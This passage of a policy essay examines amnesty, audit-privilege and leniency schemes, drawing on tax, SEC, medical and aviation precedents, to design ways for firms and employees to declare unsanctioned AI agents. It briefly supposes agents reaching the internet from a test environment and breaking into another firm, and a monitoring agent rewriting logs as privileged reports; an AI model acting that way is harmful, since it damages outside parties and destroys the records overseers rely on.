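Evans and colleagues also describe Earnhart and Harrington's study of chemical plants that already audited themselves regularly. More frequent audits improved compliance with limits on solid particles in wastewater, but not with limits on pollution that uses up oxygen. Audits may therefore work for some problems and not others, and nobody has yet shown whether they work for hidden AI agents.

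### Privilege in medicine

Since 2005, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act has given hospitals a national version of audit privilege, but no immunity. Hospitals can send reports and analyses of medical errors to outside "patient safety organizations", which look for patterns across many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't use this material in malpractice suits. The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original documents, so an injured patient can still use the hospital's records to show what a surgeon did.

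Some state courts have read the privilege narrowly. The supreme courts of Kentucky (*Tibbs v. Bunnell*, 2014) and Florida (*Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, 2017) refused to protect incident reports that state rules required hospitals to produce, even if the hospitals also sent them to a patient safety organization.

It is unclear whether the act has led hospitals to report more errors. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. That participation rate is far higher than the 4% take-up in Michigan, perhaps because the organizations help hospitals learn and cannot fine them. But it does not show how many errors the hospitals reported, or how many they would have reported without the privilege.

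### Protecting the analysis but not the logs

AI companies have a similar reason to avoid putting warnings in writing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety rules. It warns that a review showing that a company knew of potential harms and did not respond appropriately could help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. For example, if a reviewer writes in March that agents can reach the internet from a test environment, the company does nothing, and the agents break into another firm in July, the victim's lawyers would want the March report as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

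The legal risk has grown since Homewood and colleagues published their paper in May 2025. If a reviewer finds that a large developer has departed from its published framework, that finding could now also support a fine under California's SB 53.

A company that avoids reviews can still be sued, because a court can find it negligent for failing to make reasonable checks. A warning may even help a company that acts on it, by showing that the company took care. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid reviews when they expect warnings they would be unwilling to act on, such as advice to stop using their most productive agents.

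A company could ask a law firm to run the review. Homewood and colleagues note that lawyer-client privilege can protect the findings in many jurisdictions, but that law firms probably lack the expertise to assess advanced AI. Pairing lawyers with a specialist evaluator might solve this. Keeping the findings secret would still undercut one of the review's main purposes, which is to reassure outsiders, but a company that shares the report may lose the privilege.

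A narrower privilege for AI audits, modeled on the medical law, could cover an engineer's opinion about why a monitor failed or a reviewer's list of weaknesses, but not the logs of what an agent did. Logs are the closest equivalent to a patient's medical record. They exist whether or not anyone does an audit, and a company whose servers an agent attacked may have no other way to prove who was responsible. Lawmakers would also need to require companies to keep the logs, since a company that could protect its analysis but not its logs would have a reason to delete the logs.

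An inventory of agents is harder to classify because it lists facts but may not exist until an audit produces it. One solution would be to protect the auditor's document but still require the company to answer a regulator's questions about which agents it runs and what they can access. The regulator would then need to know what to ask to get the facts.

The privilege is harder to apply when AI systems audit other AI systems. The reasoning that a coding agent writes down as it works is part of the record of what happened, so it belongs with the logs. If a second agent reads those logs and writes a report on what went wrong, that report looks more like an engineer's analysis. A company could exploit this distinction by having a monitoring agent rewrite every log as an "audit report". To prevent this, the law could deny the privilege to any document that is the only surviving record of what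 an agent did.

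## Do temporary amnesties work?

Leniency policies and audit laws set no deadline, so a firm can put off reporting a violation indefinitely. A temporary amnesty ends on a fixed date, which gives firms a reason to report sooner only if they expect the authority to treat them more harshly afterwards.

The main argument for a temporary amnesty is that it can clear a backlog of violations without encouraging new ones, whereas a permanently generous discount on penalties can encourage them. A surprise amnesty can't encourage the violations it covers, because firms decided to break the rule before they knew about it. The argument fails once firms learn to expect amnesties.

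### Why firms wait for the next one

Suppose an unsanctioned agent will earn a firm $600,000 over the next year and nothing after that. If the firm declares the agent now, it pays $1 million and must switch the agent off. If the firm stays silent, the regulator has a 5% chance of finding the agent within the year and a 15% chance of finding it later. The penalty is $10 million.

| Firm's choice | Average result |
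|---|---|
| Declares now | Loses $1 million |
| Stays silent, and no second window opens | Loses $1.4 million |
| Stays silent, then declares for $1 million when a second window opens next year | Loses $0.85 million |

The firm should declare now unless it thinks the chance of a second window is above about 73%. The regulator can discourage waiting by charging more in the second window. If that charge were $1.2 million, waiting would cost the firm $1.04 million on average, so it would declare now even if it were certain of another chance.

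Expecting an amnesty can also lead a firm to break the rule. A firm would not run an agent worth $1.5 million if the expected penalty were $2 million. If it expects to declare the agent a year later for $1 million, the expected cost falls to $1.45 million, and the agent becomes worth running. *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990), a theoretical study of taxpayers, similarly found that an amnesty can reduce compliance if people expect another one with lax enforcement, but can increase it if they expect tougher enforcement next time.

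### What tax amnesties have achieved

Twenty US states held tax amnesties within four years in the 1980s. Leonard and Zeckhauser report in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* that New York's amnesty raised $360 million and that Illinois's raised the equivalent of 3.4% of the state's income tax collections. They thought much of the money would otherwise have gone uncollected, but warned that amnesties may anger honest taxpayers and make future amnesties seem more likely.

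A tax amnesty can collect a large sum without leaving the state better off in the long run, because some people might have paid later anyway and others might start to pay less. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) reports that a 1993 time-series study by Alm and Beck supported the prediction that amnesties are unlikely to bring in additional revenue. *Tax Amnesties* (Le Borgne and Baer, 2008), a review for the International Monetary Fund, concludes that successful amnesties are the exception and that the best ones rely on improving the tax authority's ability to enforce the law.

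An amnesty may improve compliance more than tougher enforcement can alone. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990), participants complied more after an amnesty combined with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone. The tax blog Taxconnections suggests this may be because people are more likely to see a sudden crackdown as unfair if they had no chance to put things right first.

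Russia held frequent tax amnesties while its enforcement was weak. The first, in 1993, gave businesses five weeks to declare unpaid taxes and threatened a penalty of three times the tax on anything the authorities found later. Businesses that declared still had to pay the tax. Assuming the penalty replaced the tax rather than being added to it, declaring was cheaper on average only if the chance of detection was above a third, and few Russian businesses had reason to think it was that high.

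The government then offered some form of relief almost every year. Alm, Martinez-Vazquez and Wallace (2009), in *Do Tax Amnesties Work?*, examined monthly tax collections from 1995 to 2000 and found that the amnesties had little effect on revenue in either the short or long run. Officials threatened more audits, but the planned budget for tax administration did not increase. In the 1999–2000 round, 216,000 businesses with overdue taxes could apply to pay over ten years, but only a tenth did. The businesses that applied owed 42% of the debt.

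Overdue taxes grew from 0.6% of Russia's GDP in 1992 to 18% in 1998. Alm and colleagues think tax amnesties made the problem worse by teaching businesses to expect forgiveness, although the government's own unpaid bills and a fiscal crisis also contributed. The state already knew about much of this debt, so identifying violators is not enough if they don't expect consequences.

### American offshore accounts

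In March 2009 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave people with undeclared foreign accounts seven months to disclose them. Participants escaped prosecution but paid up to six years of back taxes with interest, plus penalties of 20% of those taxes and 20% of the assets they disclosed. The usual penalty for wilfully failing to report an account was the greater of $100,000 or half the balance, for each violation.

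For a $1 million account hidden for three years, the usual penalty could reach $1.5 million, while the programme's penalty on the assets was $200,000. Ignoring taxes and the risk of prison, coming forward was worthwhile if the chance of detection was above about 13%.

That chance was rising. A former employee of the Swiss bank UBS had revealed how it helped Americans evade tax, and the US government demanded information about 52,000 of the bank's customers. UBS eventually had to name 4,450 of them, or about 9%. The authorities never explained how they had chosen the names, and many people believed they had picked the wealthiest evaders.

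*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) uses confidential IRS records to estimate that the whole enforcement campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. The campaign also brought in $0.6–1.2 billion a year in additional tax.

Most of the US residents who first reported a foreign account in 2009 did not use that year's tax amnesty. A 2018 draft by Johannesen and colleagues shows that about 40,000 residents a year reported a foreign account for the first time between 2005 and 2008. In 2009 the number jumped to about 90,000, of whom about 15,000 joined the amnesty. The other 35,000 or so of the increase were mostly "quiet" disclosers, who began to report their accounts without joining. They avoided the amnesty's penalties but risked prosecution if the IRS discovered their past evasion.

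Many of the quiet disclosers had probably been evading tax, though some may have paid all their taxes and only learned about the reporting rule in 2009. First-time reports of accounts in the Cayman Islands, a tax haven, rose from about 300 to 4,500, while people living outside the United States showed no comparable increase. Quiet disclosers also began to report more investment income, and US banks' own reports to the IRS did not account for that rise.

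The threat of detection therefore seems to have prompted more disclosures than the reduced penalty did. At most 15,000 of the 50,000 disclosures in 2009 depended on the amnesty, and some of those might have been made quietly without it. Participants were more likely than quiet disclosers to have large accounts or Swiss ones, which carried a greater risk of prosecution or detection. The whole campaign reached only about a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion that Americans held offshore.

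The IRS opened a second window in 2011 and an open-ended programme in 2012. It raised the penalty on assets from 20% to 25% and then to 27.5%, so people with serious violations gained less by waiting. By 2014 the programmes had drawn 45,000 disclosures and $6.5 billion in taxes and penalties. The IRS closed the last one in September 2018.

### Do disclosure schemes encourage evasion?

Langenmayr argues that people evade more tax when they know they can confess if detection becomes likely. In the model, nobody knows in advance how likely detection will be. For example, a bank employee might sell a customer list to the government, as several did in Germany.

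The same reasoning applies to a firm with an unsanctioned agent and a possible $10 million penalty. Suppose there is an even chance that a whistleblower comes forward, and the chance of detection is 40% if one does and 10% otherwise. Without a disclosure scheme, the firm's expected penalty is $2.5 million. If the firm can confess for $2 million, it will do so only if a whistleblower comes forward, and otherwise stay silent at an expected cost of $1 million. The scheme therefore lowers its average cost to $1.5 million, which makes it profitable to run agents worth between $1.5 million and $2.5 million.

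A government may still gain, because a confession saves it much of the work of building a case. Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and received 18 answers covering 12 of the 16 states. About 60% said that assessing evaded tax took significantly less work after a voluntary disclosure. The offices' rough estimates imply average costs of about €2,600 per case with a disclosure and €22,400 without one, while an average disclosure brought in €38,000–51,000.

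Langenmayr tested the theory by comparing Americans' deposits in offshore banking centres with those of a weighted group of other countries, mainly Canada. The two had moved together before the 2009 programme. Afterwards both fell, but American deposits fell less, and Langenmayr concludes that the programme increased evasion.

Deposit totals are weaker evidence than the IRS records because they include companies' money and don't fall when someone declares a hidden account but leaves the money there. The financial crisis and the euro crisis could also have affected the countries differently. Both studies could be right, because a programme could lead some people to declare old accounts and others to keep or open hidden ones.

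### Two windows for financial firms

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used amnesty windows for organizations. One, the Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation initiative (MCDC), covered bonds issued by cities, school districts and similar borrowers. These issuers promise investors regular financial reports. When they sell new bonds, they must disclose any material failure to keep such promises in the previous five years, but many had falsely stated that they had no such failures. The underwriters, which sell the bonds to investors, had failed to check these statements.

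The Share Class Selection Disclosure Initiative concerned investment advisers who had put clients into a version of a mutual fund that charged a recurring fee (a 12b-1 fee) without adequately disclosing that a cheaper version was available. The advisers or their associates often received the fee.

| | MCDC | Share Class initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 10, 2014 | February 12, 2018 |
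| Deadline | September 10, 2014, for underwriters; December 1, 2014, for issuers | June 12, 2018 |
| Penalty | Up to $100,000, $250,000 or $500,000 for underwriters, depending on revenue; none for issuers | None, but advisers had to repay the fees with interest |
| Required changes | Underwriters hired an independent consultant; issuers adopted policies and training, and filed overdue reports | Advisers corrected their disclosures and moved clients to cheaper shares where necessary |
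| Settlements | 72 underwriters, who paid $18 million; 72 issuers and other borrowers | 95 advisers, who repaid about $135 million |

The underwriters that settled under MCDC handled about 96% of the market, according to the SEC (2016). Participation may have been this high partly because the initiative resembled a cartel leniency programme. An underwriter could report an issuer's false statement without telling the issuer, as the law firm Miller Canfield explained to its clients. The SEC originally set the same deadline for both groups but then gave issuers almost three more months, so it had the underwriters' reports before issuers had to decide. The SEC later contacted issuers that had stayed silent but whose underwriters had reported them, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

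Firms could also expect the SEC to check their statements against its own sources. Issuers file their reports in a public database, so anyone can see which are late. Older filings were harder to trace because they predated the database. The SEC (2014) acknowledged the problem and said it would take documented, good-faith searches into account if it later found a violation a firm had missed.

#### Did firms report trivial violations?

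The main complaint about MCDC was that firms did not know what to report. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote that the SEC gave little or no guidance before the deadlines on what counted as a "material" failure. In its first settlements, the SEC then treated filing a financial report 45 days late as material. A cautious firm had good reason to report everything, because an unnecessary report might cost little and a missing one could bring a much larger penalty.

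The SEC's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, said in November 2014 that the cases included material violations, after an audience member at a lawyers' meeting suggested that the lapses were immaterial (Bond Case Briefs, 2014). Before discussing a settlement, SEC staff reviewed each issuer's reports and decided which violations were material, which suggests that some were not. The settlements can't show how much firms over-reported, because the SEC brought cases only over violations it considered material.

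The window still seems to have improved later disclosures. Bond Case Briefs' *MCDC Has Improved Disclosure But Issues Remain* (2016) describes a survey of more than 200 municipal bond analysts. They agreed that disclosure had improved dramatically, but only 25% were satisfied with it. Lisa Washburn, who presented the results, attributed much of the improvement to the public database. Some smaller issuers still did not understand their duties.

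Advisers could more easily tell whether the Share Class initiative applied to them. They could search their records for the 12b-1 fee and check whether the same fund had a cheaper version. The SEC had also been bringing such cases since at least 2013, and penalties in recent cases had ranged from $25,000 to more than $1.1 million, according to a Mondaq article. Advisers therefore knew roughly how much they would save by reporting.

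The SEC followed through on its threat. By April 2019 it was investigating advisers that had not come forward, according to lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC cracks down on share-class disclosure after self-reporting initiative ends* (2019). In September 2019 the SEC (2019) announced a $300,000 penalty for one of them on the same day as 16 penalty-free settlements. The initiative returned money to clients, but InvestmentNews' *SEC continues to see problems with advisers selecting too-expensive share classes* (2019) reported that month that SEC examiners were still finding the same failure.

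### Designing a window for unsanctioned agents

Suppose a legislature requires companies to register certain AI agents and gives them six months to declare existing ones without penalty. The offshore programme and both SEC windows suggest that, before the window closes, the regulator should have its own information about who is running agents. Companies that sell agents could supply much of it from their customer records. As with MCDC, the regulator could set an earlier deadline for these sellers than for their customers.

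Suppliers' lists would miss agents that a company builds on a freely downloadable model and runs on its own machines. The lists would also reveal little about leading AI labs, which supply their own agents. For these labs, the regulator would depend more on whistleblowers, inspections and perhaps the cloud companies that rent them computing power.

The regulator would also need the staff to pursue companies that stay silent. New York's AI office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026, so an amnesty there in the near future might resemble Russia's more than the SEC's. A small office could make its threat more believable by announcing that it will check a fixed number of companies after the deadline, then publishing the results.

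No legislature can guarantee that a later one won't offer another amnesty. But a new registration duty starts only once, which is a good reason to offer a single amnesty window at that point. The law could also set a higher penalty in advance for late registration, just as the IRS raised its penalty with each new programme.

The problems that the word "material" caused in MCDC suggest that a regulator should not ask companies to declare "significant" agents. Cautious companies would list every chatbot, and the regulator would spend months sorting the entries. A better test would be one that an IT department can check, such as whether the system can send messages or change files in another application without a person approving each step. This test would miss some dangerous agents, such as one that only reads confidential records, so the legislature might also need to require companies to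 declare agents that can access certain kinds of data.

A company might also make a "quiet disclosure", registering a two-year-old agent as if it were new to avoid questions about what the agent had done. The regulator would learn that the agent exists but not that it had spent two years reading customer files. To discourage this, the law could withdraw the amnesty from companies that give a false starting date. Suppliers' records would often reveal the true date.

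#### New agents after the deadline

A hidden bank account can last for decades, but people create new agents all the time. Suppose a company's employees start 30 unsanctioned agents a month and each runs for ten months, so that about 300 are running at any time. If the company disclosed all of them during an amnesty, it would have no hidden agents on the day the amnesty ended, but it would have about 300 again ten months later unless employees changed their habits. An employer that offers its own staff an amnesty faces the same problem.

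The SEC dealt with future violations by making firms change their procedures as a condition of settlement. An agent amnesty could similarly require the company to set up a quick way to approve new agents and to search regularly for any that bypass it. If these steps halved the number of new unsanctioned agents to 15 a month, the number of hidden agents would settle at about 150.

A registered agent that can read one calendar in March may have access to payroll by May, so companies would need to update the register whenever an agent gains important new permissions.

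## Will employees declare the agents they use?

A company can't register or report an agent that its employees have hidden from it, so how well a regulator's incentives work depends on what the company offers employees for declaring their agents.

Suppose employees tell their firm about 30% of the unsanctioned agents they run, and the firm tells the regulator about 80% of the agents it knows of. The regulator then hears about 24% of the unsanctioned agents. A leniency policy generous enough to make the firm report everything would raise that to only 30%. If employees declared 60% instead, the regulator would hear about 48% with no change in the firm's behaviour. The firm can also search its own network, but it tends to miss agents that run on personal accounts and devices.

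### How many employees use unapproved AI?

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) has good figures on employees' own behaviour. For the study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). KPMG advises companies on AI, but the study was not written to sell detection software.

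Among employees who used AI at work, 56% had done so without knowing whether their employer allowed it. Some 57% had used it in "non-transparent" ways, such as presenting its output as their own or avoiding revealing that they had used it. And 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. These figures include people who had done these things only rarely.

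None of these surveys measures unapproved use exactly. A worker who doesn't know the rule may be following it, and one who hides AI use from colleagues may be using a tool the company bought. The answers are also mostly about chatbots. Of those who used AI, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, while 18% used tools in the category closest to agents, which combines workflow automation with predictive analytics.

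Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. The figure comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not employees, at companies with at least 500 staff, which Microsoft commissioned in July and August 2025. Microsoft's full report on the survey, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), includes neither the figure nor the question behind it.

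Security leaders can count the agents they have found but can only guess at the rest. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for registering and controlling agents, so it benefits if customers think the problem is large. The 29% figure could still be too low, because security leaders are least likely to know about the best-hidden agents.

Usage records don't rely on what people report, but they have gaps. Microsoft's records show that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had active agents built with its simple development tools in November 2025. The count leaves out agents built with other companies' tools and doesn't separate approved agents from unapproved ones. A firm's own network logs could give a fuller count, but only for traffic that crosses the network. The security leaders estimated that 57% of employees use personal devices to reach generative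 AI for work, up from 48% a year earlier.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | Employees who use AI (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | Those who have used AI at work without knowing whether they may |
| 57% | The same employees | Those who have concealed AI use or passed off its output as their own |
| 29% | Security leaders (Microsoft) | Employees who have used unsanctioned agents |
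| 82% | A survey that the Cloud Security Alliance cites | Organizations that found at least one unknown agent or automated workflow in the past year |
| Over 80% | Microsoft's usage records | Fortune 500 companies with active agents, approved or not |

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures are shares of different groups. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI, so 56% of users is about 41% of all employees. Counting organizations instead of people makes a bigger difference. If each employee has a 1% chance of running an unknown agent, independently of the others, a firm with 20 staff has an 18% chance of having at least one. With 170 staff the chance is about 82%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure is therefore compatible with very few employees running unknown agents.

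In the Melbourne survey, employees in emerging economies were also more likely to use AI at least every few months (72%) than those in advanced economies (49%). People under-report their use, even when little is at stake. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Ling and colleagues in which respondents to a low-stakes university survey understated their AI use to look better.

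None of these numbers is strong evidence about hidden agents in particular, but they make it likely that a large firm has some.

### Why would an employee keep quiet?

Employees may hide the agents they use, most obviously to avoid discipline, but also to avoid losing the tool. They may also expect a heavier workload. If an agent saves an employee five hours a week and the manager responds by assigning five more hours of work, the employee gains nothing from declaring it. Someone whose agent does most of the job may worry that the firm will keep the agent and dismiss them.

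Employees also fear looking lazy or incompetent. The employer can waive discipline but can't control what colleagues think, so this fear is the employee's version of collateral liability. It may be especially strong among contractors. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, points out that their future work depends on clients' public reviews, which gives them a strong motive to conceal AI use. A firm that surveys only its permanent staff could miss the agents contractors use.

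As a rough example, suppose an agent saves an employee effort worth $4,000 a year, punishment would cost the employee $10,000, and the embarrassment would be equivalent to losing $1,500. If the firm finds the agent, the employee loses it and suffers both the punishment and the embarrassment, for a total loss of $15,500. With a 20% chance of being found out, staying silent costs the employee $3,100 on average.

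| What the firm does when an employee declares | Cost of declaring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes the employee and removes the agent | $15,500 | Silence |
| Waives the punishment but removes the agent | $5,500 | Silence |
| Waives the punishment and supplies an approved tool three-quarters as useful | $2,500 | Declaring |
| Waives the punishment and lets the agent stay after a quick check | $1,500 | Declaring |
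| Does the same, but adds work that takes up half the time saved | $3,500 | Silence |

To get employees to declare the agents they use, an employer has to promise not to punish them and also let them keep most of the benefit.

### Does admitting AI use damage trust?

Most of the experiments show that employees have reason to be embarrassed about disclosing their AI use. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. It included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. In each setting, some participants were told that a person or firm had used AI for a task and others were not.

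The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Reimann adds that the effect appeared even among people who used AI often.

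Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further if someone else exposes the AI use. That gives employees a reason to disclose it themselves, but only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, disclosing protects the employee's standing only when the chance of exposure is above 50%.

Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), looked at why trust falls. Ninety-four participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a dismissal notice that the managing director had sent to a coworker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw only a loading symbol. Average trust was 2.38 among those who saw the ChatGPT draft and 2.81 among the rest. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread), which researchers usually call small to medium. Participants who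 knew about ChatGPT saw the director's behaviour as less typical, and so as less committed and less authentic. A dismissal notice is unusually personal, though, so using an agent to reconcile invoices might bother people less.

People who use AI at work are also judged as less competent and less motivated, according to four experiments with 4,439 participants in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). People expected to be judged this way, and the judgments affected how participants assessed job candidates.

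In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked engineers to review identical code. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and they marked women and older workers down more. A firm that publishes a list of who uses which agent could therefore do the most harm to staff who already face bias.

#### A test that found no penalty

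That result did not recur at Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly labelled the author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not.

In the Microsoft study, the AI label lowered competence ratings by 0.07 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop was 0.31 in the earlier code-review experiment at a large Chinese technology company, and the Microsoft study was large enough to rule out an effect of that size. Calling the author junior did lower the ratings, by about five times as much as the AI label.

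Butler and colleagues think the difference comes from how common AI use is among reviewers. Nearly 98% of their participants used AI to write code, while only 41% of engineers at the Chinese company had adopted it. Reviewers there who had not adopted AI marked authors down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for those who had.

These results warrant caution. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. They did not register their analysis plan in advance or check whether each participant had noticed the label. Written reviews mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases when the code had the AI label and in 7 of 236 when it didn't, so some participants noticed, but many may not have. The researchers also measured competence and laziness, whereas Schilke and Reimann measured trust, and a colleague might consider an engineer competent but still hesitate to rely on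 work the engineer had delegated to AI.

The two code-review experiments suggest that employees will declare agents more readily in teams where most people already use AI openly. But they don't show that the penalty has disappeared, because both studied engineers who used AI as an assistant under their own name. Neither included an employee who had let an agent act alone, or who had broken a rule to do so.

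#### What workers do when others can see

To measure how workers respond to the fear of being judged, Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork in July 2025 to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. In one group the evaluator saw only how accurate each worker was, while in another the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

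Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was 79.1% when it was private and 76.4% when it was visible. They gave up accuracy even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Telling workers that the evaluator knew of their good track records made no difference.

Their fear was reasonable. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with their own pay depending on picking an accurate partner. They penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

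So an employer that makes AI use visible may discourage it, even when it is useful. The workers in Almog's study could not switch to a hidden tool, as an office worker with a phone can.

Employees who admit to using AI a little may also not be believed. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up money to punish peers who had used a language model, and punished heavier use more. They punished self-reported low use more harshly than low use they could observe directly. An employee who declares one small agent may therefore need a way to prove that there isn't a larger one. Access logs could provide it if the firm's security team checks them and doesn't share the result with the employee's colleagues.

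### What can an employer offer?

An employer could start with a short period in which staff can declare existing agents without punishment. Like a government amnesty, this works better if staff expect a search for undeclared agents afterwards. Staff should declare agents to a security team instead of their line manager, because the manager sets their workloads and writes their performance reviews.

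After that, a fast review matters more than forgiveness. In the earlier example, an employee who must switch the agent off for six months during a review loses $2,000 of its value. Declaring the agent then costs the employee $3,500, compared with $3,100 for staying silent. A one-week review would reduce the $2,000 loss to less than $100. The firm could approve low-risk agents within days and save longer reviews for agents that handle payroll or customer records.

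Approved substitutes help where the agent an employee already uses is unsafe. One healthcare security chief told Microsoft's researchers that the company was working to block unauthorized tools "but also increase what is authorized and steer people to that". Microsoft reports that security leaders are encouraging staff to use approved tools and building clear approval processes, and that 47% of organizations had specific controls on generative AI in 2025, up from 39% in 2024. Microsoft, which sells some of these remedies, doesn't report whether employees at those organizations declared more tools or hid fewer, so its survey can't show that the remedies work.

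A large employer could test without much difficulty whether amnesty and fast approval lead staff to declare their agents. It could offer both to half of its departments, chosen at random, and then search the network in all of them. Comparing the share of discovered agents that staff had already declared in each group would come close to settling the question, though the number of declarations alone would not.

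The employer must also be honest with employees about what it can't promise. If a declared agent has leaked customer data, the firm may have to notify customers and regulators, and they may ask who was responsible. The firm is treated as knowing about the leak once its security team does, and legal deadlines may then start. For that reason, some managers will prefer not to ask employees about their agents. An outside authority can weaken this motive by also being lenient about violations revealed through an internal amnesty.

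### What aviation does differently

American aviation has worked on the same problem since the 1970s. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may be the only person who knows why, and has a strong reason to keep quiet because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and can suspend them. The FAA created a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, it did so after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in the industry were not sharing safety information.

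The FAA decided that it would learn more if it did not receive the reports itself. It handed that job to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA an account of a safety problem. A strip on the form carries the person's name.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
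3. NASA removes any details that could identify the people involved, then passes urgent hazards to the FAA and publishes its findings.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can produce the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension.

The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule. It waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years and filed the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using other reports for enforcement, and the FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA.

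#### Why reporting pays

Under ordinary leniency, a violator who reports bears the collateral liability, *L*, for certain. A pilot who reports to NASA bears it only if the FAA finds out independently. With *F* again as the penalty and *p* as the chance of detection, reporting costs *pL* on average and silence costs

*p*(*F* + *L*)

Reporting lowers the pilot's expected cost by *pF*, whatever the size of *L*. If a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 (*F*) and the chance of discovery is 2% (*p*), reporting saves an expected $400, which is well worth the effort of filling in a form. This assumes that reports stay confidential, and one leak could make pilots count *L* as a cost of reporting again.

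In return, the FAA gives up the ability to retrain or suspend the pilot, since it hears about the hazard but not who was involved. The bargain makes sense because a mistake in the air is usually over by the time anyone reports it, and every other pilot can learn from it.

#### What transfers to AI agents

An unsanctioned agent keeps running after an employee reports it anonymously. If the security team learns only that "someone in finance" has given an agent access to the company's email, it can warn everyone, but it can't revoke the access. An employer could address this by having a separate office or an outside contractor take the report and help the employee secure the agent before removing the employee's name. Removing the name won't do much to hide the employee's identity in a payroll department of three people.

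The FAA's exclusion of deliberate violations is also harder for employers to copy. A firm that adopted it would protect employees who did not know they needed approval, and the Melbourne survey suggests that many are unsure, but not those who read the ban and connected an agent anyway. An employer that wants those employees to come forward has to offer more protection than the FAA does, at least for a while.

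If the amnesty copies aviation's exclusion for accidents, the firm could end up hearing only about harmless agents. Investigators don't need a confidential report to learn that a plane has crashed, but a firm may never learn that an agent has sent a customer list to the wrong server unless the employee says so.

Aviation also has programmes within companies, which are closer to what an employer would run. FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) describes a policy of forgoing enforcement when a company detects, discloses and promptly corrects its own violations. Airlines' Aviation Safety Action Programs let employees report problems without the usual fear of punishment. The regulator and the employer both offer leniency, so a pilot's report can reach the airline and then the FAA. Tyler Conklin, of the law firm Adams & Reese, warns that these programmes do not give employees blanket immunity.

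#### What can the number of reports prove?

A report to ASRS is good evidence that a type of problem exists. If twenty crews describe confusion over the same runway sign, the airport should look at the sign. The number of reports is much weaker evidence of how common a problem is, because it depends on how many people choose to file. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so stricter FAA enforcement could increase the number of reports even if flying were just as safe.

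Suppose pilots make 100 altitude errors in one year and report 40% of them, then make 80 the next year and report 60%. Reports rise from 40 to 48 even though errors fall by a fifth. Several people may also report the same event. For the same reasons, an employer should not treat a rise in declared agents as a sign that its staff are becoming more reckless, or a fall as proof that they have stopped being reckless.

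### Does an amnesty reward rule-breakers?

An employee who asked for approval in January and is still waiting in June may resent a colleague who installed an agent without asking, declared it during an amnesty and got to keep it. Others will conclude that it is foolish to ask first, and they will be right if the firm holds amnesties regularly.

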